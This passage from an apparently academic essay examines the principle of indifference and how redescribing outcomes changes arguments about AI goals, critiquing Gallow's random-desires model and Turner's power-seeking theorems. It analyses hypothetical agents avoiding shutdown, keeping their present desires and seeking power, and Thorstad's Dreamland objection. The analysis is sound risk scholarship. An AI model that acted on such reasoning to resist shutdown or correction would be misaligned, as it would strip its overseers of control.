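A problem can also have too many symmetries for any prior to satisfy. Jaynes conceded that this may be true of the wine and water problem. Norton proves that it can happen with a quantity x about which we know only that it lies between 0 and 1. We could redescribe x as 1 − x, or as 1 − √(2x − x²). Each rule keeps the range from 0 to 1, and applying it twice returns the original number. Norton argues that the prior should therefore stay the same under both. The first rule exchanges the values from 0 to 0.2 with those from 0.8 to 1, while the second exchanges them with those from 0.4 to 1. All three ranges must then have the same probability. Since the range from 0.4 to 1 includes the range from 0.8 to 1, the values from 0.4 to 0.8 must have probability zero. Repeating the argument with other starting ranges shows that every value between 0 and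 1 lies in some range of probability zero, which is impossible because the whole range has probability 1.

Jaynes could reply that such a problem is too vague to have an answer, and he later took roughly that position about complete ignorance. Norton considers the reply circular, because the only sign of vagueness is that the method has failed. The reply also makes the method less useful to someone who starts with very little knowledge.

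Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, state the principle using Haar measure, the measure that stays the same under a group's own operations. They interpret the paradox as a proof that relabelling the possibilities need not preserve these probabilities. This removes the apparent contradiction, but someone still has to choose the group. The maximum entropy rule, another proposed replacement for the principle, selects the most spread-out distribution compatible with what we know. Shackel and Rowbottom, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, find that it does no better on the chord problem and creates an additional paradox.

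### Averaging over the methods

If we do not know how someone chose the chord, we could try being indifferent between the methods. Giving Bertrand's three methods equal weight yields a probability of (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/3 = 13/36, or about 0.36. But there are many other methods, and Shackel argues that averaging over all of them requires a measure on probability distributions. Different measures give different averages, so the same paradox arises when we choose a measure.

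Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) answers part of this objection in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*. We first fix a physical model, such as a long stick that lands across the circle, and record its position on a line of length 2. We then cut the line into cells of equal length. If the weights we give to different ways of throwing the stick stay the same however we rearrange the cells, each cell must have the same average probability. The average over all ways of throwing is therefore spread evenly along the line. Infinitely many systems of weights meet this condition, and they all give 1/2 for the stick. The same method gives 1/3 if the model is two pebbles that land on the circumference, and 1/4 if it is one pebble that lands inside the circle.

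However, this answer depends on the lengths of the cells. Sassoli de Bianchi also proves that no probability distribution on the line stays the same under both rearrangements of equal cells and arbitrary stretching. To stay the same under rearrangements, the distribution must be even. But squeezing the first half of the line into the first quarter, and stretching the rest to fit, puts half the probability in that quarter, whereas an even distribution would put only a quarter there. The companion paper *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026) concludes that indifference "cannot produce a notion of size out of nothing". Sassoli de Bianchi takes the notion of size from the physical model, which works for sticks and pebbles but leaves Bertrand's original question open.

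Other recent work also limits what the principle can do by itself. In *The Principles of Probability*, Swanson (2025) builds a formal logic and uses it to state the principle rigorously, in terms of permutations of the symbols used to describe a problem. This version allows any probability from 0 to 1 in the chord problem. At the end of a 2024 book, Shackel uses a more general principle about knowledge to restrict the cases where the principle of indifference applies.

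### Huemer's explanatory order

Suppose a car has driven 100 miles in between one and two hours, so its average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour. Spreading probability evenly over the possible times gives a 1/2 chance that the drive took at most an hour and a half, while spreading it evenly over the possible speeds gives 2/3. The car's speed seems to explain how long the drive took, and not the other way round. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), the philosopher Michael Huemer proposes repairing the principle by applying it to the quantity that explains the others, which here is speed.

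The rule seems to favour edge length for the cubes, since a cube apparently has its volume because of the length of its edges, and this gives a probability of 1/2. For the chord, the rule gives no answer until we know how the chord is chosen. If we toss a straw onto the circle, the straw's line explains where the chord's midpoint is, but if we throw a dart to pick the midpoint, the dart's position explains which chord we get.

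The cube factory could be like this too. If the worker measures out the iron by volume, the volume explains the edge length, and the rule gives 1/8. A defender can reply that Huemer's rule concerns the explanations that our evidence supports, so learning about the worker should change the prior. But a person who knows only the maximum size of the cubes may not know which explanation holds. Even someone who knows that edge length explains volume still has to choose whether to spread probability evenly over the length or over another quantity, such as its square. Norton's wine and water case is harder still, because neither ratio explains the other. Huemer presents the proposal as only a partial solution.

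Huemer's proposal handles learning better than Keynes's restriction does. His popular version, *Here, I solve the problem of induction for you*, asks whether someone who has seen many honey badgers, all of them mean, may expect the next one to be mean. If every possible sequence of mean and gentle badgers is equally probable, the probability that the next one is mean is always 1/2. If instead there is an underlying chance of a badger being mean, and this chance explains the sequence, then spreading probability evenly over the possible values of the chance gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n mean badgers in a row, or 11/12 after ten. This result depends on a disputed view about chance, though. Some philosophers think chances are only summaries of what happens, in which case the sequence explains the chance.

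### Are the cases really symmetric?

The philosopher Roger White argues that the principle needs no repair, because the paradoxes come from mistaken judgements about evidence. His version of the principle says only that two propositions should get equal probabilities if the evidence supports neither more than the other.

Suppose the evidence is symmetric between four equal ranges of the cubes' face area, from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 square centimetres. Suppose it is also symmetric between edges of at most 1 cm and longer edges, which means between areas of at most 1 and areas from 1 to 4. Then "from 1 to 2" and "from 1 to 4" are both symmetric with "from 0 to 1", and so with each other. But "from 1 to 4" includes every area in "from 1 to 2" and others as well, so the evidence must support it more. The conclusion is therefore absurd, and we reached it without mentioning probabilities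 or the principle. At least one of the judgements of symmetry must be wrong, even if we cannot tell which.

This argument assumes that evidential symmetry is transitive, meaning that if A is symmetric with B, and B with C, then A is symmetric with C. Greg Novack, who also defends the principle, rejects that assumption. We may be unable to tell one shade from a second, or the second from a third, and still be able to tell the first from the third. Evidential symmetry may fail to be transitive in the same way. But equality of probability is always transitive, so a person who assigns equal probabilities to each symmetric pair would still face the original contradiction. Novack states the principle more loosely, as a ban on leaning towards one of two propositions without more reason to believe it. Perhaps someone could obey that without having a numerical probability for each.

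White's defence makes the principle consistent but less useful. In *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* (2022), Gallow distinguishes a weak principle from a strong one. The weak principle, which Gallow attributes to Keynes and White, requires equal probabilities for evidentially symmetric propositions. The strong principle adds that, without evidence, all the possibilities we recognise are evidentially symmetric. The paradoxes threaten only the strong principle, which is also the only one that lets us get probabilities from ignorance alone.

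Keynes had already noticed that symmetry requires judgement. If we draw black and white balls from an urn by hand, we assume that their colour makes no difference. If we know that the black balls are iron and the white ones tin, and we draw with a magnet, the difference matters a great deal. We have to decide which differences are relevant before the principle can apply. When we do not know enough to decide, the evidence for two propositions may simply be incomparable, and White's principle then gives them no probabilities. (Christopher Meacham argues in *Impermissive Bayesianism* that White's defence of indifference does not succeed.)

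Another way to defend the principle would be to derive it from something less controversial. Under the Principal Principle, people should match their degrees of belief to the objective chances they know about, so someone who knows that a coin is fair should believe to degree 1/2 that it will land heads. Some philosophers have claimed that this rule implies the principle of indifference. Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025) argue that it does not.

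### Sets of priors

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for a single prior. *The Principle of Indifference and Imprecise Probability* (Rinard 2014) discusses a proposal by James Joyce and Brian Weatherson to represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, so that each proposition has an interval of probabilities. We then give equal intervals, rather than equal numbers, to the propositions we cannot choose between.

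As Rinard concludes, the proposal is incoherent unless we allow intervals that run from 0 to 1. Suppose "edge at most 1 cm" has an interval from c to d. Treating the two ranges of edge length alike gives "edge over 1 cm" the same interval. "Edge at most 1 cm" is also the first of the four ranges of face area, so treating those alike gives all four the same interval. Every prior in the set must then give each of the upper three ranges of area a probability of at least c. Together these three make up "edge over 1 cm", so its probability is at least 3c. But the lower end of its interval is c, so c must be 0. Since the probabilities of the two ranges of edge length add up to 1, and both ranges have a lower end of 0, d must be 1.

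Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, objects that these wide intervals prevent learning. Suppose a factory makes either only small cubes, or small and large cubes equally often, and our set of priors contains every probability strictly between 0 and 1 that it makes only small ones. Each small cube we see doubles the odds of that hypothesis. After ten small cubes, a prior that started at even odds has reached 1,024 to 1. But a prior that started at odds of 1 to 1,024,000 has only reached 1 to 1,000, and others started lower still. The interval therefore still runs from 0 to 1, however many small cubes we see. We can restore learning by leaving out the extreme priors, but then we can no longer treat edge lengths and face areas alike.

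White has a different objection, described in the blog post *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008). In his example, you have no idea whether some claim is true. A friend who knows writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting the true one on the heads side, and paints over the coin's original markings. The coin lands with the claim facing up, so it landed heads if and only if the claim is true, and your confidence in the two should now be the same. If your confidence in the claim covered the whole interval from 0 to 1, then either your confidence in heads must spread from 1/2 to that whole interval, or your confidence in the claim must narrow to 1/2. White thinks that seeing the claim gives you no information about how the coin landed, and concludes that you should have given the claim a probability of 1/2 all along.

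Defenders of sets can accept that confidence in heads spreads out. If you had been 30% confident in the claim, seeing it face up should have lowered your confidence in heads to 30%, so knowing that the coin is fair does not always keep that confidence at 1/2. White's reasoning also leads back to Keynes's contradiction, because if we play the game with "the book is red", then "black", then "blue", it gives each colour a probability of 1/2.

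### No probabilities at all

Norton keeps the principle of indifference but drops the assumption that degrees of belief have to be probabilities. In complete ignorance, every proposition that could be true or false gets the same degree of belief, I, which lies between certainty and complete disbelief and is not a number. "Red", "not red" and "red or blue" all get I. Since these degrees do not add up as probabilities do, applying the principle to different descriptions of the cubes no longer leads to contradictions.

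Norton supports this with a story about two code books. In one, a certain number stands for "sea", and in the other it stands for "not sea". A completely ignorant person who discovers that the other book is in use has no reason to change how strongly they believe the message, so "sea" and "not sea" must have the same support. The same goes for every other proposition and its denial. Norton also assumes that a proposition never has more support than anything it implies, so "land and sea" has at most as much support as "sea". Similarly, "not sea" implies "not both land and sea", so the denial of "land and sea" has at least as much support as the denial of "sea". Since each proposition has the same support as its denial, "land and sea" also has at least as much support as "sea", and the two must be equal.

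One objection to Norton's view is that we seem to be less confident of drawing a red ball when the ball could be any of a hundred colours than when it could be either of two. A defender of Norton can reply that complete ignorance is hard to imagine. When we picture an urn, we may be assuming that the colours are mixed in roughly equal amounts, in which case we are not completely ignorant. A larger, practical problem is that if all uncertain propositions have the same value, we cannot say that any of them is probably true. Norton thinks this is the right result for someone who is completely ignorant.

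### What the repairs require of a space of goals

Each repair places different demands on an argument about the goals of an AI system:

- Keynes's restriction requires atomic goals, which do not split into further goals of the same form. "Wants the parcels sorted" is not atomic if it covers both wanting them sorted by size and wanting them sorted by address.
- Jaynes's method requires a symmetry group, a collection of changes to utility functions that leave our state of knowledge the same. Swapping utilities between outcomes is a candidate, but someone has to justify it and say what counts as one outcome.
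- Huemer's rule requires an explanatory order, with something that explains why a system has the goal it has. For a trained neural network, the numbers that training adjusts are one candidate.
- White's defence requires grounds for thinking that the evidence really is symmetric between the goals we want to compare.
- Imprecise probability requires a set of priors over goals and a reason for leaving others out. If the set leaves out nothing, the probability that a robot stays on could be anything from 0 to 1.
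- Norton's view requires no structure, but in complete ignorance "the robot stays on" and "the robot turns itself off" get the same degree of belief, whatever share of goals favours each.

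## How far does redescribing goals change the count?

If we set these demands aside, list a set of outcomes, and spread probability evenly over the utility functions over those outcomes, a definite share of goals favours staying on. But that share can change enormously if we describe the same agent differently.

### Dividing the outcomes

Suppose an agent can choose freely among ten outcomes. It is off in one of them, and on and doing various things in the other nine. We know nothing about its final goals, so we draw a utility for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest utility, and the agent is on in nine of the ten, so 90% of goals favour staying on.

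A safety inspector who only wants to know whether the agent is running might treat the nine "on" outcomes as one. That leaves two outcomes with one draw each, so 50% of goals favour staying on. An engineer might instead divide each of the nine into eleven, one for each route the agent could take between the shelves. That makes 99 "on" outcomes and one "off" outcome, so 99% of goals favour staying on.

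The "off" outcome is just as easy to divide. If there are nine "on" outcomes but the agent can shut down in any of 99 parking bays, the share is 9/108, or about 8%. With m "on" outcomes and k "off" outcomes, the share is m/(m + k), so we can get any fraction between 0 and 1 by choosing how to divide the two sides, without changing the agent's abilities.

As with the cube factory, we avoid contradiction if we choose one description and derive the probabilities for the others from it. An agent that can pick any of nine "on" outcomes will pick its favourite, so "on" is worth as much to it as the best of the nine. If each outcome's utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of nine averages 0.9 and beats "off" 90% of the time. The inspector gets 50% by giving "on" a single draw of its own, which the principle of indifference equally allows.

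The extra detail in a longer list of outcomes may be detail that the agent doesn't care about, so the longer list isn't necessarily better. Drawing a value independently for each of the nine "on" outcomes gives zero probability to agents that care only about whether they are running, since such agents would value all nine equally. Suppose instead that the nine outcomes are of three kinds, with three outcomes in each, and we know that the agent values outcomes of the same kind equally. Then there are three draws for "on" and one for "off", and the share of goals that favour "on" is 75%. We therefore can't choose the number of draws without already knowing which differences between outcomes the agent's goals could be sensitive to.

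### Changing the scale

In the example so far, the scale of the utilities makes no difference. If we cube every utility, the highest remains the highest, so the agent makes the same choice. The scale does make a difference once the agent has to take risks.

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe outcome and a gamble with an even chance of the agent's best and worst outcomes. We can set the utility of the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, because adding a constant to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change which option has the highest expected utility. The gamble has an expected utility of 1/2, so if the safe outcome has utility u, the agent gambles exactly when u is below 1/2. Under a uniform prior over u, the gamble is therefore the better option for 50% of goals.

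The number u is the chance of success at which the agent would be indifferent between the safe outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. But we could equally describe the agent by how it regards a plan with three steps, which leads to the best outcome if all three succeed and the worst if any fails. Let x be the reliability each step would need for the agent to be indifferent between the plan and the safe outcome. If the steps are independent, the plan succeeds with probability x³, so u = x³. An agent with an x of 0.7, for example, has a u of 0.343. Since u is below 1/2 whenever x is below about 0.794, a uniform prior over x makes a gamble with even odds better than the safe outcome for about 79% of goals.

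Describing goals in terms of two gambles lowers the share instead. Let x be the chance that the agent would win two gambles in a row, each of which it is only just willing to take. Then x = u², so u is below 1/2 exactly when x is below 1/4, and a uniform prior over x makes the gamble better for only 25% of goals.

All these scales cover the same agents, with the same attitudes to risk. A defender of the 50% answer could say that u has a special status because it is the utility itself. Expected utility theory explains what it means for an agent to have a u of 0.3, but not how common such agents are compared with agents whose u is 0.7.

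A better argument for 50% pairs each agent with one that has the opposite preferences, and so most wants what the first most dislikes. Reversing an agent's preferences turns u into 1 − u, so if we think every agent is exactly as probable as its opposite, u is as likely to be below 1/2 as above it. The uniform prior over u meets this condition, but the priors that give 79% and 25% do not. Ignorance may or may not require us to accept the condition, but the most detailed attempt to calculate what an agent with random desires would do is based on it.

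### Gallow's random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia, about whose desires we know almost nothing. There are finitely many worlds, or ways that things could turn out as far as Sia can tell, and Sia's desires give each world a number, as a utility function does. Each act makes some worlds more or less probable, and Sia performs the act with the highest expected utility. Gallow says that its desires are "sampled randomly" if our probabilities for these numbers meet four conditions:

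1. The number for each world has a continuous distribution, so that exact ties have probability zero.
2. We expect the same number, μ, for every world.
3. The number for a world is as likely to be above μ by any given amount as to be below μ by that amount.
4. The numbers are independent, so learning how much Sia wants some worlds tells us nothing about how much it wants the others.

Independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 meet all four conditions, and so do independent draws from a bell curve. Gallow justifies the conditions with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. If we can infer nothing about Sia's desires from its intelligence, our probabilities should not favour some desires over others.

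Gallow proves that under these conditions Sia is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as to prefer B to A, even if A is raising an army and B is watering a plant. The proof reverses Sia's desires by reflecting every number around μ, so that μ + 3 becomes μ − 3. The third and fourth conditions make the reversed desires as probable as the originals. Reversing the desires also reverses Sia's preference between A and B, so every set of desires that favours A has an equally probable counterpart that favours B.

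With three or more acts, even odds between each pair do not imply that every act is equally likely to be the best. Expected utility is an average, so if an act could lead to many different worlds, high utilities tend to cancel out low ones and the average stays close to μ. If an act is certain to lead to one world, nothing cancels out, and its expected utility is more likely to be very high or very low.

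To make this precise, Gallow adds the assumption that the numbers all follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of act A's expected utility is then σ‖P_A‖, where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if Sia performs A, and:

‖P_A‖ = √(sum of P_A(W)² over all worlds W)

The quantity ‖P_A‖ is 1 for an act that is certain to lead to one world, about 0.71 for an act with an even chance of leading to either of two, and 0.1 for an act that spreads its probability evenly over a hundred. An act with a larger ‖P_A‖ is more likely to come out best and also more likely to come out worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia has a probability of about 38% of choosing the act that leaves least to chance, and about 33% and 29% of choosing the others.

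Sia also chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1), where n is the number of available acts. This minimum is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. To be chosen, an act has to beat n − 1 rivals, and it beats each of them with probability 1/2. An act that beats one rival probably has a high expected utility, so it is more likely to beat the others too. Its chance of beating them all is therefore at least as high as it would be if the victories were independent.

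### What counts as a world

This lower bound holds only if the description of each world includes the act Sia performed. Gallow calls this a "grand world" decision. In a "small world" decision, different acts can lead to the same world. Suppose there are three possible worlds and Sia has four acts. Three of the acts are each certain to bring about a different world, and the fourth could lead to any of the three. The fourth act's expected utility is an average of the three worlds' utilities, so it can't exceed the highest of them, and the act is never better than all the others.

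If the description of each world includes the act that led to it, Sia may prefer getting a prize through the uncertain act to getting the same prize directly, perhaps because she likes surprises. By Gallow's lower bound, the uncertain act is then best with a probability of at least 1/8. If its three possible results are equally probable and the numbers follow the same bell curve, the probability is about 19%, up from zero when the descriptions left out the act.

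Gallow argues that grand worlds are the right choice because real agents can care about how they get what they want. A Sia that wants to calculate digits of pi may prefer not to interrupt its calculations to turn humanity's atoms into something else, and a model should not rule this out in advance. This is a good reason to let desires depend on acts, but it does not support the fourth condition, which requires Sia's feelings about a prize obtained one way to be independent of its feelings about the same prize obtained another way.

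### Three biases

Gallow finds three ways in which random desires make some choices more likely than others. One, discussed above, is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology generally leaves less to chance. Sia may even leave more to chance by improving its own mind, since it cannot foresee what it would choose afterwards. Protecting its own life may also leave more to chance if Sia is highly disruptive.

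Sia is also biased towards keeping its present desires, which was one of Bostrom's predictions. Suppose that it will later choose between prizes a and b, but can first replace its desires with new ones that would make it choose a. If Sia cares only about the prize, it is indifferent between keeping and changing its desires when it prefers a, and wants to keep them when it prefers b. If it may also care about the change itself, it compares the world where it changes and gets a with the better of the two worlds where it doesn't change. If the values it assigns to these three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, the world with the change is the best a third of the time, so Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3. Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions.

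The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and we draw the value Sia places on each independently from the same distribution, the first is the best a tenth of the time, so Sia waits on the first day with probability 90%. This holds whether Sia commits to a whole plan at the start or decides each day by predicting its own later choices. The example has the same structure as the one with nine "on" outcomes, so the 90% figure also depends on what we count as a separate prize.

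This last bias favours choices that could lead to more choices, even when they are also more likely to kill the agent. It is therefore not a bias towards survival, although an agent has to exist to make choices. Gallow's example is a game of Russian roulette. Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round that kills it with probability 1/6. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With a maximum of ten rounds, Sia has eleven possible plans, since it can intend to stop after any number of rounds from none to ten. If it is equally likely to adopt any of them, it plays the first round with probability 10/11.

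Gallow adds that a bias towards an act does not mean that the act is probable. People who have to name a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to say it. It is also hard to tell what the biases imply for humanity. A future without humans might be more predictable, but the success of a plan to eliminate them could depend on how they respond, which is not predictable at all. Humans could threaten Sia's later choices, but living among other agents also tends to create more decisions. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis has some truth in it but is "mostly false", and that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. (Tarsney takes the paper to show a lack of support for convergent power-seeking rather than to give a comprehensive argument against it.)

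### Dividing worlds the agent cannot control

Dividing an outcome into several makes the agent more likely to want one of them if it can choose between them, but has the opposite effect if it can't. If an act leads to a world with probability p, that world adds p² to the sum inside ‖P_A‖. If we divide it into k equally probable worlds, each adds (p/k)², and together they add only p²/k. For an act that was certain to lead to one world, this reduces ‖P_A‖ from 1 to 1/√k. Sia can still predict everything the first description included as well as before. We have only added something else to the description, such as how a distant coin lands, and given Sia separate random feelings about it.

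Suppose Sia can press any of ten buttons, each certain to lead to one world. If all the numbers follow the same bell curve, each button is best for a tenth of the possible desires. The table shows how button A's share changes when we divide some of the worlds into equally probable parts.

| Description | Share of desires for which A is best | Share that prefer A to a given rival |
|---|---|---|
| One world for each button | 10% | 50% |
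| A's world divided into four | about 2.3% | 50% |
| A's world divided ever more finely | tends to 1/512, or about 0.2% | 50% |
| Each rival's world divided into four | about 24% | 50% |
| Each rival's world divided ever more finely | tends to 1/2 | 50% |

As we divide A's world more finely, its expected utility averages more independent numbers and approaches μ. In the limit, button A is best only if all nine rivals fall below μ, which has a probability of (1/2)⁹, or 1/512. This is Gallow's lower bound for ten acts. If we divide the rivals' worlds instead, the expected utilities of all nine approach μ, and in the limit A is best whenever its own expected utility is above μ, which happens half the time.

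If we divide all ten buttons' worlds in the same way, instead of just one, the share goes back to 10%. But real acts differ in how many uncertain consequences they have, and we have to decide which of these to list. Starting a rumour has two possible results if we list only whether people believe it, but it may have millions if we list who repeats it to whom. Gallow's bias towards acts that leave less to chance therefore depends on how finely we describe their consequences. Two people who agree about everything that might happen can disagree about which act leaves less to chance, because each listed the details they thought important.

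The last column of the table does not change when we divide worlds, because Gallow's proof of even odds works for any finite number of them. This makes even odds between two acts a much more robust result than any of the shares for ten acts. But it still depends on the third condition. Suppose we draw the numbers by cubing values spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes low numbers more common than high ones. Two acts that each lead to one world still have even odds, but if we divide one act's world ever more finely, its expected utility approaches the mean, 1/4. The other act's number is above 1/4 only 37% of the time, so Sia prefers the finely divided act 63% of the time. If we take square roots instead of cubes, she prefers it 44% of the time.

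### Objections to the model

Gallow posted a draft of the paper online in 2023, and several readers criticised it in the comments. One argued that we can know that two complete plans are equally likely to be favoured and still know little about the steps they share. In the reader's example, an agent can make a million small changes to the world, or first improve its technology and then make 999,999 larger ones. An agent with random desires may be equally likely to favour either of two such plans, but nearly every optimal plan could still start with improving technology.

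The point about plans is correct, as the agent with ten outcomes shows. This agent is as likely to prefer "off" to any particular "on" outcome as the reverse, yet it stays on 90% of the time. Staying on is the first step of nine different plans, rather than a single act of the kind Gallow's proof covers. So even if an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, the probability that it takes a given first step can have almost any value, depending on how many plans begin with that step.

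It is less clear whether the technology example shows convergence. Gallow replied that there are more plans in which an agent gains power early, but that these plans also leave more to chance, and it is hard to tell which effect would be stronger. The reader then removed both effects by making the results of each action certain and keeping the number of available actions the same. Under Gallow's assumptions, this would also remove the convergence. Each first step would be followed by equally many possible histories, and if we draw a value for each history independently from the same distribution, improving technology is no more likely to be the best first step than any other. The reader's prediction depends on desires that vary more smoothly, so that larger changes to the world give an agent a better chance of reaching something it wants much more. The reader did suggest such a prior, among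 others.

Other readers rejected independence directly. If two worlds differ only in the position of one grain of sand, an agent that strongly wants one will probably want the other almost as much. One reader suggested instead using a Gaussian process, a way of drawing random functions that can give similar values to similar inputs.

Similarity between worlds affects some of Gallow's results more than others. Suppose a lamp has three settings, dim, medium and bright, and Sia's number for medium is always halfway between its numbers for dim and bright. If the numbers for dim and bright are independent draws from a bell curve, the first three conditions hold and only independence fails. Given any two settings, Sia is still equally likely to prefer either one, because each set of desires is as likely as its reverse. But medium is never the best of the three, although the lower bound for three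 acts would give it at least a 25% chance of being the best.

Similarity also makes the choice of list matter less. If we divide a world into parts whose numbers have a correlation of 0.9 (where 1 means they always move together), dividing it ever more finely reduces the spread of the average by only about 5%. If the numbers were independent, the spread would shrink towards zero. However, someone has to decide which worlds are similar. If every parcel in a warehouse is one shelf too far to the left, the arrangement is close to the correct one when measured by distance, but not when measured by how many parcels are on the correct shelf. A prior based on distance makes an agent likely to value the two arrangements similarly, but a prior based on the number of correctly placed parcels does not. Tarsney avoids this choice by assuming neither independence nor any particular pattern of similarity,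 but still uses a fixed list of outcomes.

One reader raised a more fundamental objection, calling the idea of a randomly selected goal "highly arbitrary at best and incoherent at worst". The reader thought that the only non-arbitrary measure over goals comes from how people actually train AI systems. On this view, Gallow was wrong to accept Bostrom's question, and replacing independence with a more realistic assumption would not help, because there is no fact about how probable a goal is before we know how the agent came to have it.

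A reader made a related complaint, suspecting that Gallow's model had little to do with reality. Gallow replied that the assumptions about rationality are standard, so any objection should be to the distribution over desires. Gallow added that anyone who objects to it should say which distribution to use instead when someone claims that Sia's desires are likely to favour seeking power. Gallow had chosen the most natural one available, and "was trying to be charitable to the thesis".

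This is a fair demand of people who believe the thesis, since they claim that something is likely. It has less force against a critic who thinks no distribution is correct, because that critic does not claim that Sia's desires are likely to favour anything. Gallow's own verdict that the thesis is "mostly false" is also open to this criticism. It relies on the same distribution, and someone who lists 99 ways of staying on and one way of being off can meet all four of Gallow's conditions and still conclude that 99% of goals favour survival.

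## Do the power-seeking theorems avoid choosing a measure?

Gallow had to assume a probability distribution over desires before proving anything about what Sia would do. The theorem Turner and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021 covers every reward function at once, so it seems to require no assumption about how common each one is.

### Rearranging the rewards

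The theorem is about Markov decision processes, a standard way to model an agent that acts step by step. The model has finitely many states and actions, and a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. At every step, the agent collects the reward that its reward function assigns to its current state. A policy assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At a rate of 1, the agent maximises its long-run average reward, which depends on where it ends up.

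Suppose a robot can shut down for good, or go to a sorting table, a washing bay or a loading dock and stay there. Its reward function gives these four states the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the robot goes to the state with reward 4. Of the 24 possible orders, six give reward 4 to being shut down, because the other three rewards can then be arranged in six ways. The robot stays on in the other 18.

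We can get part of this result without counting. Take any arrangement in which "off" has the highest reward, and swap the rewards of "off" and the sorting table. The robot now prefers the sorting table. Different arrangements remain different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favour staying on as favour shutting down. Turner and colleagues prove their theorem with swaps of this kind, which also explain their definition of "most". Compared with action b, action a is optimal for most reward functions if the following holds for every reward function R:

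number of arrangements of R for which only a is optimal ≥ number for which only b is optimal

Leaving ties aside, at least half of the arrangements of every reward function therefore favour a. If we are unsure which reward function an agent has, we can rearrange a probability distribution over reward functions in the same way.

One swap guarantees only that the share is at least half. In the example, swapping "off" with the washing bay and with the loading dock gives six more arrangements each, so the share is three-quarters. The 2021 paper left open whether more such swaps guarantee a larger majority, and Turner later proved that they do.

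In bigger environments, each action can lead to many sequences of states. The theorem then requires the possibilities after action a to contain a copy of the possibilities after action b, which means that swapping pairs of states turns b's possibilities into part of a's. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while a player who turns the other way can still reach thousands of end states. Turner and colleagues conclude that avoiding immediate death is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of these functions are nothing like the game's own scoring.

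### Which choices the theorem avoids

Only the order of the robot's rewards matters, so the share is three-quarters for every set of four different rewards. People who apply uniform priors to different scales will disagree about how common each set is, but not about this share. The theorem therefore avoids the cube factory problem.

The theorems avoid choosing a measure only if the copy exists. Suppose staying on sends the robot to one of the three workplaces at random instead of letting it choose. Staying on is then worth the average of the three workplaces' rewards. If one of the four states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, staying on is better in three of the four arrangements. But if one state has a reward of 0 and the others have 1, shutting down is better in three of the four. Neither option is better in most arrangements of every reward function, so we can't work out what share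 of reward functions favours staying on without deciding how common each kind is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make their condition hard to satisfy.

Their definition of power also refers to a distribution. A state's power is, roughly, how much reward an agent can expect to collect from there on, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

power of s = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (best achievable total from s − reward at s)

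Here γ is the discount rate, and the total counts a reward t steps later at γᵗ times its value. The first factor keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1, and we subtract the reward at s because the agent can no longer influence it. If we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. But if we are certain that the agent is rewarded only for being off, "off" has the highest power. Turner and colleagues therefore apply the same definition of "most" to power, and prove that states with more options have more power under at least half of the rearrangements of any bounded distribution.

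Even then, seeking power is not always optimal. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can take a path that leaves three final destinations open, or a path that leaves two of the three open. With independent uniform rewards, the first path leads to more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for any agent that prefers one of the two destinations that both paths reach. Thorstad adds that power in this sense is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent could seek it to save the whales.

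The theorem's count simply weights all arrangements equally, so its shares aren't probabilities either. Turning them into probabilities would require something like the symmetric priors that Tarsney uses, and Thorstad objects that we can infer little from permutations about how an agent will behave.

### Dreamland

The theorem takes the list of states as given and counts every state equally. So if an agent maximises its average reward and could stay in any of several places, then for each place, most reward functions make it optimal not to stay there. Turner and colleagues give the example that robots tend not to idle forever in the exact centre of a room, although they may pass through it. The argument for avoiding shutdown is the same, except that a robot cannot pass through "off" on its way to somewhere else. In the example with four states, the robot avoids the loading dock in 18 of the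 24 arrangements, the same number in which it avoids "off".

Thorstad uses this feature to reverse the theorem's conclusion by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states there in one step, but it can never leave. The states could be harmless internal activities, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the possibilities inside it contain a copy of the possibilities outside, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

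As a small example, suppose our robot can shut down into any of ten sleep modes and stay there. With the three workplaces, this makes 13 states. If we give them 13 different rewards, the highest goes to a sleep mode in 10/13 of the arrangements, so about 77% favour shutting down. Before the change, 75% favoured staying on. Adding sleep modes therefore has the same effect as dividing the "off" outcome did under a uniform prior.

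In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) thinks defenders of the theorem face a dilemma here. One option is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then designers could avoid the danger by building a Dreamland and teaching agents about it. Thorstad argues that a threat with such a simple technical fix is not good evidence of an existential risk.

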